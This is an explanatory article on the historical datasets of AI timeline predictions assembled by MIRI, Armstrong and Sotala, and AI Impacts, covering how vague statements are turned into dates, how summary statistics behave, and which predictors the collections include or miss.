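# Statistical analyses of historical datasets of AI timeline predictions

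## What are these datasets, and who built them?

AI timeline predictions are public statements about when machines will match human intelligence. People have made them since at least 1950, and since the 1990s a few researchers have gathered them, turned each one into a year and looked for patterns. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commissioned the main collection, which dates from 2012. It holds 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 give some kind of date. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the first analysis in 2012, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, published a corrected version of the collection in 2015.

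The entries vary widely. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine clever enough to design a better one, and wrote that "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in a study of past AI forecasts. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil wrote that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029", meaning that it will pass for a person in conversation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, give Kurzweil's sentence as an example of a prediction that needs no interpretation.

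One of these predictions is admittedly a guess, another is a disputed quotation, and the two earliest dates passed long ago. We can learn little about how people forecast AI from any one of them. Armstrong and Sotala compared several dozen to see whether forecasters keep placing AI about twenty years ahead, whether they place it near the end of their own lives, whether experts differ from journalists and amateurs, and whether current predictions differ from those that have already failed. They wanted to know how far to trust such dates and concluded that everyone should be much less certain.

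One of Armstrong and Sotala's main findings was that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, and other writers repeated the claim. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had mistakenly reached this finding by misreading a spreadsheet column, and both men agreed.

### From a conference talk to a public database

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made an early attempt to compare such predictions. In 1993 she gave a talk titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a festival in Linz, Austria. She had looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and she plotted each predicted date against the year the predictor would turn seventy. She never wrote the talk up and did not keep the data. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, described the talk in a book, and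 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, quoted that description in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium.

Kelly wrote the post in 2007 and made a new chart for it. With a researcher's help, he collected all the predictions he could find of the Singularity, the point when superhuman AI would make the future impossible to foresee, along with the predictors' birthdates. Based on these, he proposed the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict favourable future technologies will arrive within their own lifetimes. Garreau is Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope.

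Maes and Kelly each started with one suspicion and gathered cases relevant to it. The Singularity Institute wanted a broader collection. Since its founding in 2000, it had argued that smarter-than-human AI could threaten humanity's survival, so when such AI might arrive mattered to its work. The institute and its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote the 2016 study of past forecasts, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature systematically for predictions about AI. Sotala then sorted the predictions into categories. Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, read the statements that implied a date and assigned a single year to each.

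In August 2012 Armstrong posted a first set of charts on the discussion site LessWrong, in *AI timeline predictions*, and called the list "necessarily incomplete". On 22 August a second post, *AI timeline prediction data*, made the spreadsheet public in two versions, one with Armstrong's dates and one without. He asked readers to work from the version without his dates, to settle their own rules before they began, and to report their results whether or not they matched his. He also spoke about the findings at that year's Singularity Summit, and the full paper appeared in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference.

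The Singularity Institute announced the paper to supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It also told them that it would soon change its name, because it had sold the Summit to another organisation, Singularity University. The name change is why later writers refer to the "MIRI dataset", although the 2012 paper credits the Singularity Institute. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarised the timeline results again, including the mistaken result about experts, and added close readings of five well-known predictions.

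AI Impacts took up Armstrong's invitation in May 2015. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the editors removed entries, added some they knew were missing, fixed small errors and re-dated the statements using a different rule. Their version had 65 timeline predictions at the time. They kept the deleted entries on a separate sheet, most with a reason for the deletion, so readers can check or undo the cuts. They continued to change the file as they found mistakes, so the current spreadsheet may not match every published figure.

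Katja Grace, who wrote for AI Impacts, found the error about experts after going through the original spreadsheet in detail for this work. Sotala (2016) wrote in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that she could find it only because the data was open for anyone to download.

### What a row holds, and how 257 became 95

Each row of the original dataset records one statement, including who made it, the year, a quotation or summary, and a set of category codes. For timeline predictions, Armstrong's version adds the single year to which he reduced the statement, which he called a median estimate. Ages are recorded for many of the predictors.

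One row of the dataset is Armstrong's own prediction, from an unpublished 2007 manuscript, that AI would arrive in 2207. He included it in the analysis as a non-expert's prediction and noted that he no longer stood by it. The time to AI is the predicted date minus the year of the prediction, which is 200 years for Armstrong's prediction and 16 years for Good's 1962 statement. Most of the later analyses use this quantity because it makes forecasts from different decades comparable.

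Eight of the codes describe how the person arrived at the prediction. With a causal model, the person reasons from known facts to their consequences. With a noncausal model, they extend a trend without explaining it, as people do with Moore's law, the long-run growth in the number of transistors on a chip. With the outside view, they group AI with other cases that seem similar and assume that it will follow the same course. Another code is for philosophical argument, and the codes for expert authority and non-expert authority cover predictions that rest on somebody's judgment. The last two are "restatement" and "unclear". No column in the public file records whether the predictor is an expert, but Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly thought the expert authority column did.

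The figure of 257 is so much larger than 95 because Armstrong and Sotala defined a prediction very broadly, as anything that constrains what one expects of the future. They distinguished four types:

- timelines and outcomes, such as a date by which a machine will pass the Turing test
- scenarios, such as the claim that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment
- plans, such as building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan
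- issues and metastatements, which include arguments that AI is impossible

On this definition, the argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies counts as a prediction, though it contains no date. For the timeline analysis, Armstrong kept only the 95 entries that he could construe as giving a time for human-level AI. He stressed the word "construed" because very few people had named a year and attached a 50% chance to it. Some gave ranges, and some entries were summary results of surveys rather than individual forecasts.

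The selection distorts comparisons across time by making the early part of the record look more optimistic than opinion was at the time. Armstrong noticed that in the early decades of computing people were quite willing to call AI impossible, and that such claims later became rarer while forecasts of "a century or two" became more common. The 95 predictions leave out claims that AI is impossible, because they give no date, but include forecasts of 200 years.

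### The statistics

The analyses use a handful of simple tools, including two averages, the mean and the median. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, and the median is the middle value when they are in order. For example, Good predicted 1978, Kurzweil 2029 and Armstrong 2207. The median of these dates is 2029 and the mean is about 2071. Replacing 2207 with 3012, another date proposed in the collection, raises the mean to about 2340 but leaves the median at 2029. In a set of 65 entries, making one late date a thousand years later raises the mean by about fifteen years and doesn't change the median.

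The real data behave in the same way. Using Armstrong's dates, AI Impacts found that the editing moved the dataset's mean from 2040 to 2046 but left its median at 2030. AI Impacts called its own means "fairly meaningless" for this reason, and the medians are more informative. Armstrong's "median estimate" is the year he assigned to a single statement, so the median of the dataset is the middle value of all those estimates.

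A histogram divides a range of values into intervals and draws a bar for each, with a height equal to the number of predictions in that interval. A histogram that Armstrong made in 2016 has sixteen bars. Each covers five years of predicted time to AI, except the last, which covers everything from 75 years up. If 95 predictions were spread evenly, each bar would hold about six, so two or three extra predictions in one bar are enough to produce what looks like a peak.

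A cumulative distribution avoids the choice of intervals. For each year, it gives the share of predictors whose predicted date is that year or earlier, which is not the same as the probability that AI will exist by then. For the three dates from Good, Kurzweil and Armstrong, the curve is zero until 1978, when it rises to one third, then rises to two thirds in 2029 and one in 2207. The median is the year in which the curve passes one half. AI Impacts used such curves to compare groups of people, since the vertical gap between two curves in any year is the difference in the share of each group expecting AI by that year.

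Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1, where one falls steadily as the other rises, to +1, where they rise together. AI Impacts reports a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years until the predicted arrival of AI. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, in this case less than 2%. Data can still have a clear pattern when *r* is near zero. For example, if every forecaster in every decade had said "twenty years from now", the predicted time to AI would not depend on the year of the prediction, but the regularity would be striking.

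### What counts as human-level AI

These calculations assume that the dates refer to roughly the same event. Armstrong and Sotala defined AI as a machine "capable of human-comparable cognitive performance", and noted that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be the less ambiguous modern term, but they did not hold the entries to that definition. When an audience member at the Singularity Summit asked whether he had filtered the data by what people meant by AGI, Armstrong said he had not tried. According to the transcript of the talk, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), he kept any prediction of something "in the vicinity of an AGI" because he had so little data that dividing it into categories would have let him say even less.

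Predictors meant quite different things by AI. The machine in Darrach's article would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, whereas Kurzweil's has to hold a convincing conversation. After working through the collection, Grace (2015) observed in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some people have in mind a nearly perfect replica of a human, and others a program that can undercut human workers without resembling them. Some require consciousness. Some require that the machine cost no more than a person, and others ignore cost. Grace concluded that the predictions are probably about different events, which people could reasonably expect at fairly different times.

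More recent surveys, which spell out their definitions, show how much a definition can change a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two medians from a large 2023 expert survey. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. Those answers are 69 years apart within one survey, and the historical datasets pool statements whose definitions nobody fixed in advance.

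## How is a vague statement turned into a date?

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". John McCarthy said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser (2016) collected both remarks. Before anyone can average or plot such statements, a coder has to assign each one a year, and reasonable readings of the same statement can differ by decades. Armstrong and AI Impacts used different rules to assign the years.

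### Armstrong's rules

Armstrong published four rules for his median estimates along with the data:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so that 2030 to 2045 becomes 2037.
- If the predictor gave a year and a 50% likelihood, he took that year.
- If the entry collected the opinions of several experts, he took the prediction of the median expert.
- If the predictor gave a date only for partial AI, or only for superintelligent AI, he took that date unchanged.

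Armstrong added that he used only dates the predictor had given or the midpoint of a range. This kept him from adjusting a prediction towards what he thought the person must have meant.

Armstrong knew that the rule about partial and superintelligent AI would leave some dates wrong. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 presumably expects human-level AI by then, so 2060 is probably too late. A date for partial AI is probably too early. Armstrong didn't adjust these dates because the list had few predictions of either kind, and about equal numbers of each. If the errors are of similar size, they should roughly cancel in an average, though the individual dates would still be wrong. Sometimes it is hard to tell which kind of AI a predictor means. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala remarked that one has to read the paper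 carefully to find out what would count as one.

The rules do not settle whether phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" describe a range or a deadline. "Within thirty years", written in 2000, gives 2015 if read as a range and 2030 if read as a deadline. "During this century", written in 2005, gives 2052 or 2100. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers and decided case by case, so another careful reader could follow all four rules and arrive at different years.

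Other wordings are even vaguer. In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016. A coder would have to guess how long Minsky expected to live and decide whether "may" expresses a prediction at all.

### Two dates instead of one

AI Impacts replaced the single year with two, and a statement can supply either or both. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year by which a statement implies that it is still less likely than not. One of AI Impacts' examples, "AI will arrive in about 2045", has a minPY and a maxIY of 2045. Another, "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050", has a maxIY of 2050 but no minPY, because the speaker hasn't said when AI becomes likely.

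Let *m* be the year in which someone's probability that AI exists passes one half. If the person says that AI will exist by 2060, we learn only that *m* is 2060 or earlier, and if they say that it will not exist by 2080, we learn that *m* is 2080 or later. A minPY is therefore an upper limit on *m* and a maxIY is a lower limit, which is easy to get backwards given their names. In June 2015 Grace published a chart of the data whose caption appears to swap the two labels, so the definitions on the dataset page are the ones to use.

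AI Impacts says it coded what a statement implies and did not try to recover the speaker's full opinion. The recorded date therefore depends heavily on what the speaker was talking about. Suppose someone thinks AI is more likely than not by 2020, and an interviewer asks whether there will be AI in 2060. If the person says yes, the coder enters a minPY of 2060, forty years after the person's real date. For this reason, AI Impacts treats its curve of minPY dates as an upper bound, with people's real 50% dates falling somewhere earlier.

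I. J. Good's predictions show how misleading it can be to read these codes as beliefs. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would more probably than not be built "within the twentieth century". In 1970 his estimate was "c. 1994 ± 10". The minPY dates are 1978, 2000 and 1994, as if Good had moved his estimate 22 years later and then six years earlier. But he could have written the 1965 sentence while still expecting the machine in 1978. Good had become less optimistic by 1970, as Muehlhauser notes, but the 1965 wording doesn't show whether he already was in 1965.

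### The same statements under both schemes

The table applies both sets of rules to seven statements. The first four are examples from AI Impacts or close variants. The dates follow from the published rules, assuming the statements were made in 2010, and may differ from those in the spreadsheets.

| Statement | Year made | Armstrong's median estimate | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will come in about 100 years | 2010 | 2110 | 2110 | 2110 |
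| AI will come within about 100 years | 2010 | 2060 as a range, 2110 as a deadline | 2110 | none |
| AI will obviously exist before 3000 | 2010 | 2505 as a range, 3000 as a deadline | 3000 | none |
| AI will not be here by 2080 | 2010 | 2080 | none | 2080 |
| Good: "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | 1959 | 1980 as a range, 1979 from the central figure | 1979 | 1979 |
| Good: more probable than not "within the twentieth century" | 1965 | 1982 as a range, 2000 as a deadline | 2000 | none |
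| McCarthy: "five to 500 years" | 1977 | 2229 | 2477 | 1982 |

AI Impacts illustrated its doubts about Armstrong's measure with the phrases "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years." The midpoint rule can date these predictions fifty years apart, though the people making them probably don't disagree by that much. Both predictions have the same minPY.

The sentence about the year 3000 shows the opposite weakness. Its minPY is 3000, and AI Impacts warned that a reader of the spreadsheet may easily forget that the speaker thought AI was likely long before then. The midpoint, 2505, doesn't describe the speaker's opinion any better. The word "obviously" suggests that the speaker is close to certain of AI by 3000, but a minPY requires only that AI be more likely than not by that date. Neither scheme uses "obviously", which is the most informative word in the sentence.

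A reverse prediction states that AI will not have arrived by some date, as in "AI will not be here by 2080." Armstrong's published rules do not mention these. Since he used only dates that the predictor gave, 2080 is the natural entry, but this puts it in a column of expected arrival dates when the speaker has only ruled out earlier ones. AI Impacts can leave the minPY blank for such a statement.

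When a range is as wide as McCarthy's, the date depends heavily on how the midpoint is calculated. Halfway between five and 500 years is about 252 years, which gives 2229 when counted from 1977. But McCarthy said in the same interview that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he seems to have meant that nobody could know when these would come. A person who offers a hundredfold range is probably thinking in multiples, and the midpoint in multiples is fifty years, because fifty is ten times five and a tenth of 500. That gives 2027, two centuries earlier. AI Impacts published no rule for ranges, but taking the two ends literally yields a maxIY of 1982 and a minPY of 2477, which at least preserves McCarthy's uncertainty.

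Good explicitly gave his uncertainty as a factor of 1½. Dividing his twenty years by 1½ gives about thirteen and multiplying gives thirty, so his range, counted from 1959, runs from 1972 to 1989. Its midpoint, rounded down, is 1980, a year later than his own central figure of 1979. The starting year is also open to choice, because *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is the published version of a lecture he gave in December 1958. Counting from the lecture moves the central date to 1978.

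The larger difficulty is a condition in the same sentence. Good's guess applied only if the work "is done during the next 100 years", which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at 70%, and twenty years was his even-odds figure given the condition, his overall probability of AI by 1979 was half of 70%, or 35%. On this strict reading, 1979 is only a maxIY, and the minPY is 2059, when the hundred years run out. Ignoring the condition gives a minPY of 1979, eighty years earlier.

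### How far the scheme moves the summary

In AI Impacts' figures, the medians are fairly stable despite disagreements of this size over single statements, but the means are not.

| Dates used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's median estimates, original dataset | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's median estimates, edited dataset | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, edited dataset | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY, edited dataset | 2067 | 2033 |

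Changing the entries raised the dataset's mean by six years, and recoding the edited dataset raised it by another 21. The medians differ by at most seven years, and Grace summarised the individual predictions as having a median "somewhere in the 2030s, depending on how you count".

The extreme dates that skew the means are all late, because nobody predicts that AI will arrive before the present, but a forecast can be any distance in the future. Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions include seven for dates after 2100, and Grace left the prediction of 3012, made in 2012, off the June 2015 chart.

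The choice of scheme affects these late predictions most. Halving the interval changes a date by fifteen years for "within thirty years" and by five hundred for "within a thousand years". If a coder read the 3012 prediction as a range and entered 2512, that decision alone would lower the mean of 65 dates by nearly eight years.

The minPY median is probably later than Armstrong's because a minPY is the far end of a "within" statement, whereas Armstrong sometimes used the middle. The median maxIY and the median minPY are only four years apart. Many predictions of the "about 2045" kind have the same year in both columns, which brings the medians closer together. The medians also describe different, overlapping sets of statements, because reverse predictions count only towards the maxIY median and statements such as "before 3000" count only towards the minPY median. The gap therefore does not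 mean that a typical forecaster thought AI unlikely until 2033 and likely from 2037.

Claims about where predictions cluster depend on the coding much more than claims about the median do. Suppose that twenty of the 95 statements say "within thirty years" and that a coder switches all of them from the midpoint, fifteen years, to the deadline, thirty years. The mean predicted time to AI rises by only about three years, but about a fifth of the predictions move from fifteen years to thirty on a histogram. A coder who halves every "within forty years" also creates a cluster of predictions at exactly twenty years.

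### What a single date leaves out

A forecaster's 50% year doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Starting in 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, 20 of the 37 people interviewed gave full numerical answers, and the median dates were 2025, 2035 and 2070. If we keep only 2035, we lose a 45-year spread, most of it after 2035. Each median summarises the group at one probability, so individual experts could be far more or less certain than this spread suggests.

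*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the exact question, which was conditional on favourable political and economic development and no global catastrophe. All twenty complete answers went into AI Impacts' edited dataset, along with seven others that had enough detail. The dates from these interviews are therefore forecasts of what happens if nothing goes badly wrong, although they look like unconditional forecasts in the spreadsheet. Good's estimate of twenty years was similarly conditional on the work being done within a century.

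More recent statements raise the same problems. When an online magazine asked six commentators for a year with 50% confidence, the economist Robin Hanson answered roughly 2150 and added that he was "pretty sure" AI would not come in the next thirty years. Both schemes would keep 2150 and drop the second remark, although it is more informative about how he would plan for the near future. The pseudonymous writer roon gave two dates, 2027 for the digital world and 2037 for the real world. Treating those as a range would produce the midpoint, 2032, which roon did not propose for either world.

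Here the researchers already disagree about what counts as AI. Kruel had tried to settle this by specifying a machine "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) contrasts two of the researchers' interpretations of the question. Pei Wang, who works on general AI, took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, but not necessarily with the same behaviour or abilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI scientists, rephrased it as when AI could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people.

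A machine could meet Nilsson's test by methods quite unlike human thought, and a machine built on Wang's principles might be unable to hold most jobs. We know about this difference only because both men could explain themselves in interviews. AI Impacts points out that a reader of a brief survey would have misunderstood at least one of them. On the same page, it notes that people also use the word "predict" differently: some name the year in which AI becomes more likely than not, and others the year in which it seems almost certain. Two people who agree completely about the future could therefore give dates decades apart.

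Sometimes the surrounding text casts doubt on whether a statement is about human-level AI. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", which gives a minPY of 1980. Muehlhauser read the whole passage and found that Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in some manual work, some services and some kinds of problem solving. Simon's argument there was about which work it would be economical to automate, so it does not strictly contradict the quotation. But a coder who sees only the quotation would not know there was doubt about whether it referred to human-level AI.

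### Checking the coding

Neither Armstrong's post nor the 2012 paper reports a comparison of his dates with a second coder's. AI Impacts' recoding is the closest thing to such a comparison, but it changed both the coder and the rule. The 21-year difference in the means therefore doesn't measure how closely two people would agree if they followed the same instructions.

Double coding would answer that question. Two people would date every statement separately, using the same written instructions, and then compare their results. To measure agreement on the choice between range and deadline, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. If two coders agree on 80% of the "within" statements and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3 divided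 by 0.5, or 0.6. For the years, they could report how many pairs of dates fall within five years of each other. Disagreements would also show which statements are truly ambiguous. Written definitions help prevent simpler mistakes too. Sotala traced the false result about experts to a misunderstanding between him and his co-author over what his codes meant.

Blind coding would hide who made the prediction from the person assigning the date. A coder who knows that a phrase comes from a famous optimist may read it as a nearer date, and one who expects everybody to say "twenty years" may settle doubtful cases that way. Armstrong and Sotala recommended a similar check for judging the arguments of non-experts, suggesting that readers ask whether a forecast would seem more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or from Warren Buffett. They do not say that Armstrong took any such precaution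 with the dates. The year of the statement could also be hidden if the coder entered "30" for "in thirty years" and a spreadsheet added the year afterwards. Someone would have to remove names and dates from the extracts while leaving enough context to interpret them.

Language models make it easy to code statements a second or a tenth time, but they bring their own difficulties. *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* (Magnus, 2026) is an informal example. Magnus, an AI assistant developed by the writer Daniel Miessler, went through an archive of more than 3,000 of Miessler's posts and graded his predictions about AI. The article discloses the relationship, but an assistant grading its developer is a poor substitute for an independent rater.

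Probability words such as "likely" are another obstacle. Researchers have studied what numbers people attach to these words since the 1960s, when CIA analysts took up the question to improve intelligence reports (Kejriwal, 2026). Work at the USC Information Sciences Institute found that language models and people interpret them differently, and that changing a pronoun can be enough to make a model treat the same sentence as more confident. Anyone using a model to code forecasts would need to test it against human coders on these words, with names and pronouns removed. Removing names may not be enough for well-known quotations, which a model can recognise from its training data. Agreement among models is also weaker evidence than agreement among people if the models were trained on much the same text.

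Interval coding addresses a different weakness, the false precision of a single year. The coder records the earliest and latest 50% dates that a statement allows, and leaves an end open if the statement sets no limit there. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, a later collection, similarly lists "<2030" for a survey at a 2011 conference. AI Impacts' two dates contain most of the information needed for interval coding, but summarising each column separately hides how wide the intervals are.

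The seven statements in the first table show how much this matters. Each statement's maxIY sets a lower limit on the speaker's 50% date, and its minPY sets an upper limit. Where there is no maxIY, the lower limit is the year of the statement, and where there is no minPY, there is no upper limit. The median lower limit is 2010 and the median upper limit is 2110, so the median of the seven speakers' actual 50% dates could lie anywhere between those years. Armstrong's rules give a median of 2080 if the coder treats every open wording as a range and 2110 if the coder treats it as a deadline, both within that range.

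## Whose predictions were counted, and whose were left out?

The summary depends on whose statements are in the dataset, however carefully each one is dated. AI Impacts cut the list from 95 entries to 65, mostly for good reasons, but editing could do little about the larger gaps. People who thought AI impossible or very distant rarely gave a date, and most of those who did give one came from a few small circles.

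### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts removed five main kinds of entry:

- summary results of large surveys, which the original dataset had listed as single predictions
- the same prediction taken from different sources
- predictions by the same person less than ten years apart
- statements that did not seem to be about general AI
- data that somebody appeared to have collected in a biased way, where the editors could not correct the bias

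They also added predictions, so they must have deleted more than thirty entries to end up with 65. They did not publish a count for each kind.

A 1972 survey shows why survey summaries were a poor fit for the original dataset. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported when 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50 years (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). The dataset counted the survey as one prediction, dated by the median answer, which fell between 20 and 50 years. The 67 respondents together therefore had the same weight as I. J. Good alone.

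AI Impacts left out survey medians because it considered them too different from individual public statements to pool. The decision was reasonable, but it removed the most cautious evidence from the early record. The six remaining statements from before 1980 all put AI less than thirty years away, so anyone who treats them as representative will overestimate how optimistic people were at the time.

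Repeated predictions can overrepresent one person's opinion by counting it several times. Kurzweil called 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", so entering it from every book and interview would create a peak at 2029 that reflected only his view. Good, by contrast, changed his dates. The ten-year rule allows at most two of his four statements, those of 1959 and 1970. Keeping the 1965 statement instead would mean dropping the other three, so the choice affects both the dates and the number of entries.

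AI Impacts did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's analysis on the edited list. Armstrong and Sotala's findings were mostly judgments, such as whether two groups looked different on a chart. If the editors had looked at the new charts and disagreed, nobody could have known whether this was because the data had changed or because different people were judging it. The 2012 findings are therefore still based on the uncorrected list, and AI Impacts studied some of the same questions with other methods.

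### Predictions that AI will not arrive

Some of the bias that AI Impacts tried to remove came from recording only one side of a disagreement. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor made a public $20,000 bet about the Turing test. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), which sets out the rules, describes it as the intended first bet in a series run by the Long Now Foundation, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kapor made the prediction, "By 2029 no computer — or machine intelligence — will have passed the Turing test", and Kurzweil argued against it.

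Kurzweil and Kapor took opposite sides on whether AI would arrive by 2029, but the original dataset included only Kurzweil's prediction, as AI Impacts notes in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*. AI Impacts codes Kurzweil's side as a minPY of 2029 and Kapor's as a maxIY of 2029.

In the other case, somebody had apparently asked the members of a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The original dataset recorded each "within 70 years" answer as a prediction of 70 years and ignored the rest. The median of these entries therefore depended on the cutoff in the question and gave almost no information about the members' views. In a group of twenty, the median would be 70 years whether five members or fifteen said "within 70 years", and it would have been 40 if the question had asked about 40 years.

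The answers are useful if the collector keeps all of them. If five out of twenty people expect AI within 70 years, that share, a quarter, is one point on the group's cumulative curve. A second question about 30 years would give another point. But calculating a share requires knowing how many people said no. AI Impacts therefore advises anyone collecting predictions to record opinions that AI will come after a date as well as opinions that it will come before.

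A subtler bias can arise before anyone collects predictions, because some people have no reason to publish theirs. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050, and who each expect AI in a different decade of the twenty-first century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it in their books. The other five have no reason to, because they don't expect AI to exist by then. If we place each forecast in the middle of its decade, the median for all ten writers is 2050, but the median for the five who mention AI is 2025. Someone collecting predictions from the books would get a median 25 years earlier than that of the whole group, even if they made no mistakes and none of the writers exaggerated.

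AI Impacts believes that it has at least partly corrected the recording error in the edited dataset. But adding Kapor's prediction does not change the most quoted number, the median minPY of 2037, because his prediction has no minPY. That median covers only predictions of when AI would come.

### People who gave no date

Armstrong and Sotala's charts plot dates, so they can show Good's guess of 1978 but not the view that AI will never arrive. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a machine could never match the human mind. He relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "there is no proof of this sentence", which the system can't prove. Lucas held that a machine couldn't recognise that its own such sentence was true, whereas people can. Armstrong and Sotala cite this argument, and also a 1987 paper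 by the philosopher Dale Jacquette as an example of someone declaring AI impossible.

A median can include people who say "never" if their answer is treated as later than every date. With 65 dated predictions, the median is the 33rd in order. Adding ten people who say "never" makes it the 38th, which will usually be a later year. A cumulative curve would level off at 65 out of 75, or about 87%, with the rest being people who expect no AI at all. A mean can't include them, because "never" has no numerical value.

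A coder would have to read each argument closely before entering it in a dataset, because some philosophers who deny that machines can think make no claim about what machines will do. John Searle's Chinese Room argument holds that a computer could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word. Armstrong and Sotala note that a machine with perfectly human behaviour would not refute some versions of this argument, so entering Searle as "never" would be a mistake if the dataset is about abilities. They also cite the computer scientist Bruce Edmonds, who argued that no intelligence can perform better than average in every possible circumstance. His argument allows for a machine that outperforms people in every situation a person will ever meet, even though it sounds like a proof against AI.

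Armstrong and Sotala also wanted to extract something testable from claims that AI is impossible. They suggested replacing Lucas's conclusion with the weaker claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with. This is more likely to be true, but it removes Lucas's answer on timing, which was "never".

Other doubters did not call AI impossible but declined to name a year, so coders had no date to enter for them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI research began, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than us were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser thinks that Shannon did not consider human-level AI plausible within a few decades. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered several bets on what computers would eventually do, and John Pierce, a research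 director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Muehlhauser writes that the great majority of early AI publications contain no forecast of when human-level AI might come. Most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but less motivated to write about it. Muehlhauser looked for more pessimistic forecasts by AI scientists of that period and found none, but people who thought the question premature would have left no forecasts to find. Michie's survey is better evidence because respondents only had to tick an answer, and 42% of them chose more than fifty years.

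### A few small circles

Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in the edited dataset by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Eighteen came from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Together these make 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser prints 29 for the rest, evidently a slip for 19.)

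The futurists used mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4 to discuss the Singularity and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Those who did not post on these lists talked or corresponded with several people who did. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they answered much the same questions within about a year of each other, and Muehlhauser finds it tempting to treat the interviews as a survey.

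AI Impacts' counts make the interviews look even more important. AI Impacts counts 27 interviewees in the dataset, of whom it classes ten as AGI researchers and thirteen as other AI researchers. Muehlhauser's total was 23 rather than 27, which may be because the file changed or because he placed some interviewees in another group. For all predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts counts 13 by AGI researchers and 16 by other AI researchers. If these counts refer to the same version, Kruel's interviews supply 23 of the 29 recent predictions by researchers, and a chart of those predictions largely reflects whom Kruel, a blogger, chose to interview and who replied.

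For other periods, the dataset includes hardly anyone. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. For all three, they extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate for the human brain. Companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems, during the early 1980s, but the dataset can't show what the people building them expected of human-level AI.

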